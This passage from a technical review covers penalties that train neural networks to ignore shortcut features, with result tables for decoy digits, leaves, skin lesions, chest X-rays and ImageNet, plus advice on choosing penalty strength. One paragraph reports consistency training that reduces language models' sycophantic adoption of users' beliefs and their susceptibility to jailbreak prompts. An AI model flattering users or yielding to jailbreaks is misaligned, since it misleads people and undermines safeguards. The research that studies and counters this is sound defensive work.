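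Ghitu and colleagues derive a guarantee for interval training that weakens with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs. They get it by limiting each weight separately. Considering changes to all the inputs at once gives a guarantee that doesn't weaken as that number grows.

### Digits, plants and skin lesions

Heo and colleagues compared the methods on their harder version of Decoy MNIST, photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, and images of skin lesions. The leaf test images have a uniform background. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three runs.

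| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 / 10.5 | 71.3 / 54.8 | 77.3 / 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 / 46.2 | 72.4 / 68.2 | 76.4 / 60.2 |
| CDEP | 14.5 / 10.0 | 67.9 / 54.2 | 73.4 / 60.9 |
| Noise | 29.5 / 19.5 | 76.3 / 64.5 | 77.1 / 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 / 51.4 | 79.8 / 78.5 | 78.7 / 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 / 47.6 | 76.6 / 73.8 | 75.1 / 64.2 |
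| Search and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.8 | 79.4 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 67.5 |
| Intervals and gradient penalty | 96.9 / 95.0 | 81.7 / 80.1 | 78.4 / 65.2 |

The gain from combining methods is by far the largest on the digits. Every pixel in the decoy half of those images reveals the label. The gradient penalty left only small gradients across the image. Interval training left much larger gradients over the decoy (a median of 6.7, compared with 0.0023 for the gradient penalty), but its gradients over the digit were about 20 times larger still. So the gradient penalty reduced the response to the decoy, and interval training preserved the response to the digit.

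The ranking of the single methods on the digits is less certain. In a separate table of results at different settings, the gradient penalty's best average is 64.1%, not 72.5%, and that row is identical to the result for a different baseline. Worst-case search scored between 57% and 75% for values of κ from 1 to 5. None of this casts doubt on the combined result, which stayed above 91% across a fairly wide range of settings. However, the validation images helped with tuning because their decoys were also misleading.

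Search also improved other attribution penalties on the digits, raising average accuracy from 14.5% to 84.8% for CDEP (the contextual decomposition penalty) and from 26.7% to 80.5% for integrated gradients.

CDEP alone did worse than ordinary training on the digits, although its developers reported good results on the original Decoy MNIST. Heo and colleagues point to the much larger decoy in their version as an explanation. On the skin lesions, Heo and colleagues trained a small network from scratch and measured worst-group accuracy, whereas the CDEP team used a pretrained network and reported F1 and AUC. The comparison is therefore a poor guide to how CDEP would do with a pretrained network.

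On the leaves, search alone did slightly better than search combined with the gradient penalty. With strong noise added to the backgrounds, however, the combination had a worst-group accuracy of 50.8%, compared with 34.8% for the gradient penalty alone and 22.0% for ordinary training. With weak noise, the combination and the gradient penalty alone did about equally well.

The skin-lesion averages hide a trade-off. Only benign lesions have coloured patches, so the fairest test is on the images without patches.

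| Training | Benign, no patch | Cancer | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9% | 79.6% | 67.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 62.2% | 67.2% |
| Worst-case search | 65.4% | 71.7% | 68.6% |
| Interval bounds | 68.4% | 67.7% | 68.1% |
| Search and gradient penalty | 69.6% | 70.4% | 70.0% |

Some of the lost accuracy on cancers is expected, because the absence of a patch is evidence of cancer in the training data, and a network that stops using this evidence will call more lesions benign. But the gradient penalty lowered accuracy on cancers by more than it raised accuracy on benign lesions. In a clinic, that would mean fewer false alarms but more missed cancers. The size of the loss is uncertain, since the gradient penalty's accuracy on cancers has a standard deviation of 11 points.

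Heo and colleagues also painted over the patches on benign images. This lowered accuracy on those images from 99.0% to 62.2% for the network trained with worst-case search and from 98.5% to 81.6% for the network trained with intervals. Both networks therefore still relied on the patch, although the results varied a lot between runs. The network trained with intervals probably relied on it less, because intervals cover every change within κ and not only the changes that a search finds.

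### Salient ImageNet and core sensitivity

Planted decoys are easy to mask, but natural photographs need annotations for each class. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) had people label the features of a trained network instead of outlining every image. For each of 232 classes in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, workers judged whether the network's five most important features belonged to the object. They judged that 1,000 features did (core) and 160 did not (spurious). Maps of where each feature was active then served as masks. Singla and colleagues extended the method to all 1,000 classes, producing more than a million masks.

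They also introduced a measure called relative core sensitivity. Core accuracy is the accuracy with noise added everywhere except the core region, and spurious accuracy is the accuracy with noise added to the core region. A network that tolerates any noise will score well on both, so the measure divides the gap between them by the largest gap possible for their average $\bar a$:

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\text{core}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{spurious}}}{2\min(\bar a,\, 1 - \bar a)}$$

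For example, if core accuracy is 52.0% and spurious accuracy is 12.1%, their average is 32.1%, so the largest possible gap is 64.1 points. The actual gap is 39.9 points, which gives a sensitivity of 0.62.

Singla and colleagues trained a 50-layer network on the masks for all 1,000 classes, with four runs per method.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
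| Ordinary | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise outside the core region | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

Combining the two again worked best, without lowering clean accuracy. Core accuracy favours the networks trained with noise because it is measured with the same kind of noise. But spurious accuracy fell as well, which tolerance to noise can't explain. Singla and colleagues had to leave the noise out of a random half of the batches because the networks otherwise overfitted to it and lost clean accuracy.

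The mask is essential because training a network to withstand worst-case changes to the whole image may increase its reliance on spurious features. Singla and colleagues also tested existing networks trained this way and found that they had a lower core sensitivity than ordinary networks of the same family (0.38 against 0.44).

Heo and colleagues used only six of the classes, with about 600 images, and started from a pretrained network. They multiplied the core sensitivity by 100.

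| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy with noise on irrelevant regions | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4% | 87.5% | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3% | 82.2% | 52.5 |
| Worst-case search | 93.8% | 90.2% | 58.7 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 94.6% | 93.8% | 65.0 |

Noise reduced the gradient-penalised network's accuracy less than the ordinary network's, but the ordinary network was still more accurate with noise. A higher core sensitivity therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions. Noise reduced the combined method's accuracy by only 0.8 points. The test set has about 150 images, so the combined method's 1.8-point drop in clean accuracy is about three images, and the gradient penalty's 8.1-point drop is about twelve. The gradient penalty's effect on clean accuracy may also depend on the setting, since it caused no drop in the much larger experiment by Singla and colleagues.

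### Work from 2025 and 2026

Ghitu and colleagues retested interval training in 2025 and found a smaller benefit from combining it with the gradient penalty. On the standard Decoy MNIST, which has small decoys, average accuracy was 89.7% with intervals, 92.2% with the gradient penalty and 93.1% with both. Intervals helped more than the gradient penalty on the skin lesions, where worst-group accuracy was 69.6% with intervals, 63.0% with the gradient penalty and 70.9% with both.

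Their own method, which penalises the masked gradient throughout a neighbourhood of each training point, applies the search for a worst case to the gradient instead of the task loss:

$$\lambda \max_{\lVert \xi \rVert \le \epsilon} \big\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \big\rVert_2$$

They approximate the maximum with random samples, search or intervals. But their printed procedures measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. That change is zero for a linear model, even one that relies heavily on the shortcut, so the procedures don't quite match the loss.

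On Salient ImageNet, the search version matched the accuracy of ordinary training (99.1%) and raised core sensitivity from 48.5 to 68.5. The interval version did best on the digits and leaves, but its accuracy dropped quickly when the number of layers changed.

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) train with noise instead of masks. They compress each image into a few variables meant to vary independently, then add noise to each variable in proportion to its correlation with the label. They also train the classifier to give similar outputs with and without the noise. They prove that, for small noise, this amounts to penalising the gradient and curvature along the noisy variables.

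One test of the method used digits with colour as the shortcut. When colour matched the label in every training image, the method reached 70.3% accuracy on images with the colours reversed, compared with 0% for ordinary training. Adding equal noise to every variable gave no improvement. When colour carried no information, the method reduced in-distribution accuracy from 74.4% to 68.8% because it still added noise to useful variables.

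The method assumes that the shortcut correlates more strongly with the label than the core features do. That holds for these digits because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit's shape. If a core feature had the strongest correlation, the method would suppress it most.

For language models, a similar idea is called consistency training. The irrelevant input is a cue in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is probably B. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond the same way with and without such cues, by matching either their outputs or their internal activations. Both methods were equally good at reducing the tendency to adopt users' beliefs, but matching outputs worked better against prompts meant to get around a model's refusals.

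*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compared four versions of consistency training on two small language models. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong cues, but they reduced the influence of correct cues by about as much. Training a model to ignore a feature also stops it from using the feature's useful information. The same happens in the two-feature linear model when the shortcut remains partly reliable.

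The effect also depended on where the cue appeared. All the training cues came before the question. In one of the models, matching activations removed 82% of the harmful cue-following when the cue came before the answer options, but only 17% when a cue of similar strength came after them. Training against some changes to an irrelevant feature may therefore give little protection against others.

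## Choosing the strength and obtaining the masks

People usually choose a regulariser's strength by training with several values and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data. This works badly for a feature regulariser because the validation data normally come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcut, so a network that stops using the shortcut scores worse on them. In the two-feature linear model, the error on such data is lowest at λ = 0, so tuning λ this way switches the penalty off.

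Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, had this problem with a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They penalised attributions that differed from the words people had marked as evidence, tried λ = 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4, and chose the value by task loss on validation data from the same source as the training data. When the attributions came from attention weights combined across all layers, the penalty term ended at 0.064, although training on that term alone reduced it to 0.032. The attributions matched the marked words barely better than without a penalty (an AUC of 0.287 against 0.279). Values of λ up to 100 brought the term to its minimum but raised the task loss, so they would not have been chosen by that criterion.

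The table shows what some other ways of choosing λ would give in the two-feature model.

| Way of choosing λ | λ | Error, in-distribution | Error, shortcut broken | Error, shortcut weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution validation data | 0 | 0.167 | 1.278 | 0.500 |
| Equal loss terms | 0.375 | 0.204 | 0.846 | 0.352 |
| Validation data with the shortcut weakened | 0.75 | 0.250 | 0.694 | 0.333 |
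| Limit of 0.1 on the shortcut's weight | 4.25 | 0.408 | 0.518 | 0.415 |
| Validation data with the shortcut broken | ∞ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

### Making the two loss terms equal

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the cross-entropy and the penalty are about the same size. The penalty is then large enough to discourage the network from relying on features the masks mark as irrelevant, but the network still learns from the labels. In their experiment, accuracy on shifted data was highest there, and being off by a factor of ten made little difference. With a much larger λ, the cross-entropy became negligible and the network did no better than guessing.

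The rule needs no shifted data, and it adjusts for the units of the penalty, which vary so much that a value of λ copied from another paper is of little use. Ross and colleagues mostly used λ = 1,000. Rao and colleagues used values between 0.000005 and 0.01, depending on the loss. In *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, Zhang and colleagues searched from 10⁻⁹ to 1 for two penalties and from 1 to 10⁹ for a third.

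However, the rule ignores how much the shortcut will change. In the two-feature model trained without a penalty, the task loss is 0.167 and the squared weight on the shortcut is 0.444, so making the two terms equal requires λ = 0.375. That value works well if the shortcut only weakens, but leaves a large error if it breaks. The tolerance to the choice of λ isn't general either. When the shortcut breaks, a λ ten times smaller gives an error of 1.206, almost as bad as no penalty, while a λ ten times larger gives 0.522.

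The timing of the comparison also matters, because an effective penalty shrinks during training. In the two-feature model, the penalty after training never exceeds 37% of the task loss, whatever the value of λ, so raising λ can't make the two terms match at that point. Ross and colleagues compared the terms at the start of training.

Dembinsky and colleagues used the rule to check their λ values, which ran from 0.05 to 1. Their unweighted penalty on attributions outside the object ranged from the same order of magnitude as the classification loss to two orders smaller, so the rule would have given a λ well above 1 for some networks. They considered their range sufficient because small values already changed the attributions and larger ones added little. But reliance on the shortcut may still change after the attributions level off.

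### Validation data in which the shortcut fails

The most direct solution is to choose λ on data where the shortcut is absent or its link to the label is altered, as Heo et al. and Zhang et al. did. Most users don't have such data. Those who do could also add some of it to the training set, which might make the penalty less necessary.

The shift in the validation data also has to resemble the shift in deployment. If the shortcut fails completely in the validation data, tuning λ on that data favours an infinite value. In the two-feature model, an infinite λ is no better than no penalty if the shortcut only weakens in deployment.

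Published results can look better than a user should expect if the researchers had access to shifted data that the user lacks. Rao and colleagues avoided this with the bird photographs. The standard validation set mixes birds and backgrounds evenly, just like the test set, so using it to choose settings would leak information about the test. They removed the combinations missing from training from the validation set and chose when to stop training by accuracy on the rest.

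Dembinsky and colleagues did the opposite. For each method, their main results use whichever of five values of λ gave the highest accuracy on the shifted test images, and report the accuracy on those same images. (In their appendix, they say they tuned λ on the validation set, which conflicts with this.) Picking the best of five makes even a useless penalty look helpful. Each result is the median of five training runs, so if single runs varied with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, the best of five equally useless settings would appear to gain about 0.6 points on average. The average gains they report for penalties on attributions are at most 1.6 points, so part of these gains could be due to the selection.

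### Keeping every model that no other beats

For their everyday photographs, Rao and colleagues kept a set of candidate networks instead of naming a single best λ. They trained each configuration with three values of λ and scored the network after every pass through the data, which gave 150 candidates per configuration on VOC. The scores were F1, the share of attribution inside the box, and the overlap with the box. They dropped a candidate if another was at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The remaining candidates form the Pareto front.

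For example, suppose three networks have F1 scores of 80%, 79% and 78%, and put 50%, 65% and 60% of their attribution inside the box. The second beats the third on both measures, so the user can discard the third. The choice between the first two depends on how much F1 the user would give up for better-placed attributions. To pick networks for their illustrations, Rao and colleagues took the highest share of attribution inside the box among those that lost no more than 5 points of F1.

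Comparing loss functions by their Pareto fronts is fair because the result doesn't depend on one lucky λ. The front is less useful for choosing a model. In the two-feature model, raising λ always shrinks the shortcut's attribution and increases the in-distribution error, so every λ from zero to infinity is on the front.

A Pareto front also helps only if its scores predict performance on new data. Ferreira and colleagues trained each method 15 times and found that neither the F1 score on the original kind of review nor the agreement with the marked words predicted which runs would do well on reviews from other sources. But those reviews differ from the training data in many ways, and the scores might be more predictive where a single known shortcut fails.

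### Setting a bound instead of a strength

Another option is to decide how large the penalty term $R$ may be and let training find the λ that keeps it there. The problem becomes

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\theta) \le b$$

where $L$ is the task loss and $b$ is the bound. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the simplest method for large networks, which treats λ as a second quantity to learn. Combined with the way Ferreira and colleagues chose which version of the network to keep, it gives this algorithm:

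1. Choose $b$, a learning rate $\alpha$ for the weights and a step size $\eta$ for λ. Start with λ = 0.
2. Compute $L$ and $R$ on a batch of training examples.
3. Update the strength: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(R - b)\big)$.
4. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\,(L + \lambda R)$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, saving the network at intervals along with both losses on validation data.
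6. Discard every saved network whose validation penalty is more than 10% above the bound, and keep the one with the lowest task loss among the rest.

While the penalty is above the bound, λ grows and the penalty gets more weight in the loss. Once the penalty falls below the bound, λ shrinks and the task gets relatively more weight. Step 4 is the same as in ordinary penalised training, and setting $\eta$ to zero keeps λ fixed. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) describes a variant that updates λ only after each full pass through the data, which should make the updates less noisy.

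In the two-feature model, someone who wants the shortcut's weight to be at most 0.1 would set $b = 0.01$, because the penalty is the squared weight. The algorithm then settles at λ = 4.25, which would be hard to guess.

A fixed penalty with the right λ gives the same answer there, but not on every problem. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\sin x$ at most 0.5. The solution is $x = \pi/6$. Minimising $\cos x + \lambda \sin x$ gives $x = \pi/2$ for every λ below 1, which breaks the limit, and $x = 0$ for every λ above 1, which satisfies the limit but makes $\cos x$ larger than necessary. A network with a trade-off of this shape would jump from full use of the shortcut to none. The networks that Ross and colleagues trained on Toy Color didn't jump, since they mixed both rules over a wide range of λ. The basic algorithm also fails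 on the cosine example, and needs an extra term that damps the changes in λ.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared the two approaches on a small classification task, where the average predicted probability of one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed strengths and then as step sizes for λ. None of the fixed strengths came within one point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest fixed strength. A finer search might have found a fixed strength that worked, but each attempt requires a full training run. In two tests, adjusting λ during training lengthened runs by only 1.6% to 5.2%.

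These tests didn't involve penalties on features, for which the right bound is much less clear. A limit on memory or on a predicted probability is directly interpretable, but nobody knows which value of an attribution penalty corresponds to an acceptable reliance on the shortcut. Ramirez and colleagues themselves say that a fixed penalty may suit proxies with no clear threshold.

Ferreira and colleagues first trained three networks on the penalty alone and averaged the lowest values they reached. They used this average as the bound on validation data, and about 1.5 times the equivalent training figure as the bound during training. Such a strict bound suited their aim of studying classifiers whose attributions were as plausible as possible. Used as a general rule, it would amount to an almost infinite λ, and it lowered accuracy even on new kinds of text when attributions were computed through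 the whole network. Training can also become unstable, and with one attribution method only about a third of the runs reduced both losses.

The algorithm therefore replaces the difficult choice of λ with a difficult choice of $b$. A bad choice of $b$ is easier to notice, though, because a λ that never stops growing often means that the network can't satisfy the bound.

### How many masks a penalty needs

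On Toy Color, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, to make the network switch from the corner rule to the top-row rule. When they put annotated images in every batch, 50 were enough. With random batches of 256, an average of 0.64 of those 50 images would have appeared per batch, and about half the batches would have contained none. Putting them in every batch also shows them to the network more often, which has much the same effect as raising λ.

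When Rao and colleagues annotated only 1% of VOC (25 images), the share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while F1 fell by 0.3 points. The overlap with the boxes improved by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5 points. Annotating 10% of the images gave very similar results to annotating all of them. These figures measure only where the attributions fall, but the gains on the bird photographs also came from annotating boxes on 1% of the images.

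To make up for the missing boxes, they used values of λ 100 times larger for the Energy loss. The two-feature model shows why this can work. If only a fraction $q$ of the examples have masks, the average penalty is $q\lambda w_2^2$, so dividing λ by $q$ restores it to $\lambda w_2^2$. In a deep network, the annotated examples also have to resemble the rest, because the gradient can differ between inputs.

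If only some examples have masks and λ changes during training, a batch can contain no annotated examples. $R$ is then zero, and step 3 of the algorithm lowers λ regardless of which features the network relies on. Averaging $R$ over annotated examples only, and skipping the update when there are none, would avoid this.

### Incomplete and wrong masks

A mask can miss part of the shortcut or cover part of the core feature, and the second mistake is harder to repair. In the two-feature model with λ = 4, correct masks give an error of 0.519 when the shortcut breaks. If half of the masks miss the shortcut, the error rises to 0.558, and doubling λ reverses the increase. If all the masks cover the shortcut but half of them also cover the core feature, the error is 0.693, and a larger λ doesn't help because it suppresses both features.

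Even a few mistakes of this kind limit how large λ can usefully be. If 10% of the masks also cover the core feature, the error when the shortcut breaks is lowest near λ = 5, at 0.553, and rises to 0.849 at λ = 100. With perfect masks, a larger λ always reduces this error. This supports Ross and colleagues' decision to penalise masked inputs instead of deleting them.

Leaving the same part of the shortcut unmasked in every example is worse than leaving some examples entirely unmasked, because the network can still rely on that part at any λ.

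The Energy loss worked well with the enlarged bounding boxes that Rao and colleagues tested, but those boxes still contained the whole object. The test therefore provides little evidence about boxes that are misplaced or too small, which would cause the loss to penalise the core feature.

Dembinsky and colleagues built the images in their benchmark themselves, so they knew which pixels belonged to the object, and their masks are close to ideal. Their results therefore show how well the penalties can work with better masks than most users will have.

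### Masks made by models

Some shortcuts are easy to find automatically, such as the coloured patches on the skin images. When no simple rule works, another network can be used to produce the masks. Zhang and colleagues set aside 1% or 10% of their X-rays before adding text tags to the rest, and trained a teacher network on the X-rays they had set aside. They then computed the teacher's input gradients on the tagged images and marked every pixel with a gradient below a threshold as irrelevant. The teacher's training images had no tags that predicted the label, so its gradients on the tags should mostly be small.

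The resulting masks were far from accurate, though better than random ones, which covered about 1.9% of the tag pixels. Raising the threshold made the masks cover more of the tag but also more of the relevant anatomy. Masks from the teacher trained on 1% of the images were almost as good as those from the teacher trained on 10%.

On chest X-rays, the activation penalty worked well with either set of masks. The final networks clearly outperformed their teachers, which had F1 scores of 0.668 with 1% of the images and 0.869 with 10%. With random masks, two of the three types of network still relied on the tags.

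The results on knee X-rays were worse. Even with the lowest threshold, only DenseNet-121 kept a good score, and it remained somewhat sensitive to the tags. VGG-16 relied on them, and ResNet-18 didn't train well. Raising the threshold made the masks cover more of the tags, but DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 became more dependent on the tags, so penalising a larger area evidently doesn't make up for inaccurate masks.

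The method also requires a small set of images without the shortcut. These images could serve as validation data for choosing λ. Zhang and colleagues had shifted data for choosing λ, so their results don't show how well teacher masks work without such data.

Language models can draft masks for text. Ferreira and colleagues marked the evidence in five business reviews by hand and gave them to Llama 3 8B Instruct as examples. The model annotated 50 more, and the researchers corrected its output where necessary, but they don't report how often they had to. They used these masks only to evaluate attributions. For training, a person would have to check far more examples or accept that some of the penalty will fall on the wrong words.

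## What the penalties cost and return in accuracy

A penalised network can lose in-distribution accuracy for two different reasons. It may have stopped using the shortcut, which did help on data like the training set, or the penalty may have weakened its use of core features. To tell these apart, a researcher can train another network on data in which the shortcut carries no information, and use its accuracy to split the drop:

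$$A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{penalised}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{ordinary}} - A_{\text{shortcut-free}})}_{\text{lost help}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{shortcut-free}} - A_{\text{penalised}})}_{\text{damage}}$$

In the two-feature linear model, an infinite penalty on the non-core feature raises in-distribution error from 0.167 to 0.5, entirely because the model loses the help that feature gave. If the mask also covers the core feature, the error rises to 1, and the extra 0.5 is damage from suppressing the core feature.

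Zhang and colleagues' activation penalty greatly increased error on knee X-rays with informative text tags. A network trained without informative tags had about the same error, so almost all of the increase came from losing the information in the tags.

### Chest X-rays with and without a shortcut

Viviano and colleagues ran the most direct test of when a penalty improves accuracy and when it reduces it. They built two versions of each of two chest X-ray tasks, one with a shortcut and one without.

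The first task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from the PadChest collection and the NIH. In the version with a shortcut, 90% of the training patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, while in the validation and test sets 90% came from the NIH. The masks marked the edges of the image as irrelevant. The second task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken. Its masks came from boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease. The training sets for the two tasks had 5,542 and 2,696 images, respectively.

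The researchers compared ordinary training with five alternatives. Three were GradMask, the 2017 gradient penalty and ActDiff. ActDiff penalises differences between the hidden values for an image and for a copy with a scrambled background. The fourth, an adversarial method, trains a second network to distinguish those two sets of hidden values and trains the classifier to prevent this. The fifth and simplest trains only on images with scrambled backgrounds. The table gives the average test AUC over ten runs.

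| Training | Heart, link reversed | Heart, no link | Pneumonia, link reversed | Pneumonia, no link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Scrambled backgrounds | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

If the shortcut appears in 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones in training, and the test set reverses those proportions, ranking patients by the shortcut alone gives an AUC of 0.90 on data like the training set and 0.10 on the test set. The ordinary pneumonia network scored 0.20 on the reversed test set, and therefore relied very heavily on the shortcut.

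In the columns without a link, the source or view doesn't help predict the disease, so a network can't lose accuracy there by ignoring it. ActDiff's drops of 0.30 and 0.16 must therefore come from damage to core features, the loss of other useful context outside the mask, or failed training. Failed training is likely for the heart task, where the AUC had a standard deviation of 0.20 between runs. GradMask barely reduced accuracy in either task.

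The gains on the heart task are modest. GradMask gained 0.04, about 2.2 standard errors, and ActDiff gained 0.03, about 1.6 standard errors. Scrambling the backgrounds, the best method, closed less than a third of the gap between 0.70 and the 0.93 that ordinary training reached without the link.

Two of the results are weaker evidence about the penalties than they seem. The drop to 0.57 with the 2017 penalty on the heart task is more likely due to a low learning rate than to the penalty itself. The search for settings had chosen λ = 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, and a learning rate about 12 times lower than that of ordinary training. For pneumonia, the search chose the same λ but kept the learning rate of ordinary training, and the penalty made no difference (0.21 against 0.20).

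ActDiff's rise from 0.20 to 0.68 on pneumonia is also doubtful. Viviano and colleagues suspected that their smallest λ was still too strong for the data without a link, so they repeated the search with values down to 10⁻¹⁶. This restored the AUC to 0.93 on the heart task. On pneumonia, the AUC was still only 0.61 without the link (λ about 10⁻¹⁵), and it was 0.71 with the link reversed (λ about 10⁻¹²). Viviano and colleagues suggest that small masks make the penalty powerful even at tiny strengths. But the derivative of ActDiff's distance with respect to the hidden values never exceeds 1 in length, so at these strengths rounding errors would probably be much larger than the penalty's effect.

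Something else in the training must therefore explain much of both the gain and the loss. One candidate is the learning rate, since the run that reached 0.71 used one almost 600 times lower than ordinary training did. Another is batch normalisation, a standard part of this type of network that rescales hidden values using running averages. The scrambled images also pass through the network, so they may change those averages whatever the value of λ.

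In the experiments with a reversed link, the link was reversed in both the validation and test data. Viviano and colleagues also trained networks with λ fixed at 1, using validation data that had the same link as the training data. This gave in-distribution and shifted results for the same networks, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Heart, in-distribution | Heart, reversed | Pneumonia, in-distribution | Pneumonia, reversed |
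|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Scrambled backgrounds | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

GradMask improved both figures on the heart task, but no method did better than guessing on the reversed pneumonia data. Ordinary training scored 0.37 on that data, compared with 0.20 before with the same settings, so small differences between methods on this task mean little.

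**Attributions and accuracy.** The researchers also measured how well each network's attributions matched the masks. They selected the pixels with the largest attributions, taking as many as the mask contained, and divided the area shared with the mask by the combined area of the two. On the artificial images of crosses, networks with better overlap also had a better AUC. On the X-rays, the two were hardly related. Scrambled backgrounds gave the best AUC on hearts with the link reversed, but slightly less overlap than ordinary training (0.38 against 0.40 for input gradients). On pneumonia with the link reversed, GradMask had the best overlap (0.17) but did no better than guessing. ActDiff had the best AUC there, but less overlap than ordinary training (0.08 against 0.10).

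### Six correction methods on the same images

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compares methods on Decoy MNIST, a clothing version of Decoy MNIST, and images of skin lesions. One method penalises Grad-CAM maps, which combine the activations of a late layer with their gradients. Another, HINT, rewards attribution in the relevant region. A third adds corrected copies of the training images and uses no penalty. On Decoy MNIST, every method raised test accuracy from 78.9% to at least 96.6%. The methods differ more on the other two datasets.

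| Training | Clothing, training images | Clothing, random decoys | Skin lesions, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, data without decoys | 98.7% | 89.1% | – |
| Ordinary | 99.5% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| 2017 gradient penalty | 98.7% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 90.2% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence penalty | 96.6% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 89.8% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 99.0% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
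| Corrected copies | 99.1% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

The first row shows the shortcut-free network, the baseline for telling whether a penalty damages a network or only removes the shortcut's help. The gradient penalty matches this baseline on both sets of clothing pictures, so there is no sign of damage. CDEP and the Grad-CAM penalty fit their own training images about 9 points worse than the baseline, even though those images contain a decoy that reveals the answer, which suggests damage. HINT's network fits the training images well but fails when the decoys are random, so it evidently still relies on them.

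No method improved accuracy on the skin lesion images, where the coloured patches occur naturally. Heat maps of a network trained with the gradient penalty highlighted dark corners in the images, so the network may have replaced the patches with another shortcut. The influence penalty reduced test accuracy by 8 points and training accuracy from 100% to 92.6%.

The researchers also tested each method with arbitrary masks, which should bring no benefit. CDEP still raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 for correct masks, so almost all of its gain there must come from some general effect on training. The gradient penalty gained only 3.3 points with arbitrary masks, compared with 19.9 with correct ones. The influence penalty lowered accuracy by 22.1 points with arbitrary masks, which makes it risky when annotations are poor.

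In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tried 15 combinations of methods on the same digit and clothing datasets, and none beat the best single method by more than 0.1 points. Adding HINT to the gradient penalty lowered accuracy on the digits from 98.8% to 94.4%. Heo and colleagues saw much larger gains from combining a gradient penalty with worst-case search, but on a harder task where neither was enough alone.

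### Language models on new kinds of text

Tests with planted shortcuts favour penalties, because the researcher knows exactly what to mask. *ER-Test* (2022) covers a less favourable case, where the test texts come from a different source than the training texts and nobody has identified a shortcut. BigBird-Base, a pretrained language model, learned to classify short film reviews as positive or negative and was then tested on reviews of products, restaurants and films. For a second task, it learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and was tested on a broader collection of sentence pairs.

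The regulariser pulled the model's word attributions towards the words people had marked as evidence. The researchers tried three sources of attributions and six ways of measuring the mismatch, with three runs of each. The table shows a selection of the results, using accuracy for sentiment and F1 averaged over the classes for inference.

| Attribution and loss | Sentiment, original source | Sentiment, mean of three new sources | Inference, original source | Inference, new source |
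|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.9 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Gradient × input, absolute difference | 94.1 | 94.0 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Gradient × input, ranking | 94.4 | 87.3 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Attention, absolute difference | 93.9 | 94.4 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 81.5 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

The ranking loss requires only that marked words score higher than unmarked ones. With gradient-based attributions, it gave the best inference results but lowered sentiment accuracy on new sources. This drop doesn't show up in accuracy on the original reviews, where all the sentiment models score about 94%.

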